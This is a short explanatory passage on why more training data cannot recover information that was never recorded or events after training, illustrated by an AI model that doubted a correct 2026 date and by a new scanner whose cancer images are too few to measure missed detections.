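More training data also can't recover detail from a pixel that recorded no light, or include anything that happens after training ends. This second limit is why a correct date in 2026 looked staged to Mythos 5. Similarly, if a clinic installs a new model of scanner next year, no current training set will contain its images. A few hundred of those images would be enough to show that the recall rate had doubled, but they would include too few cancers to show whether the system was missing more cancers than before.
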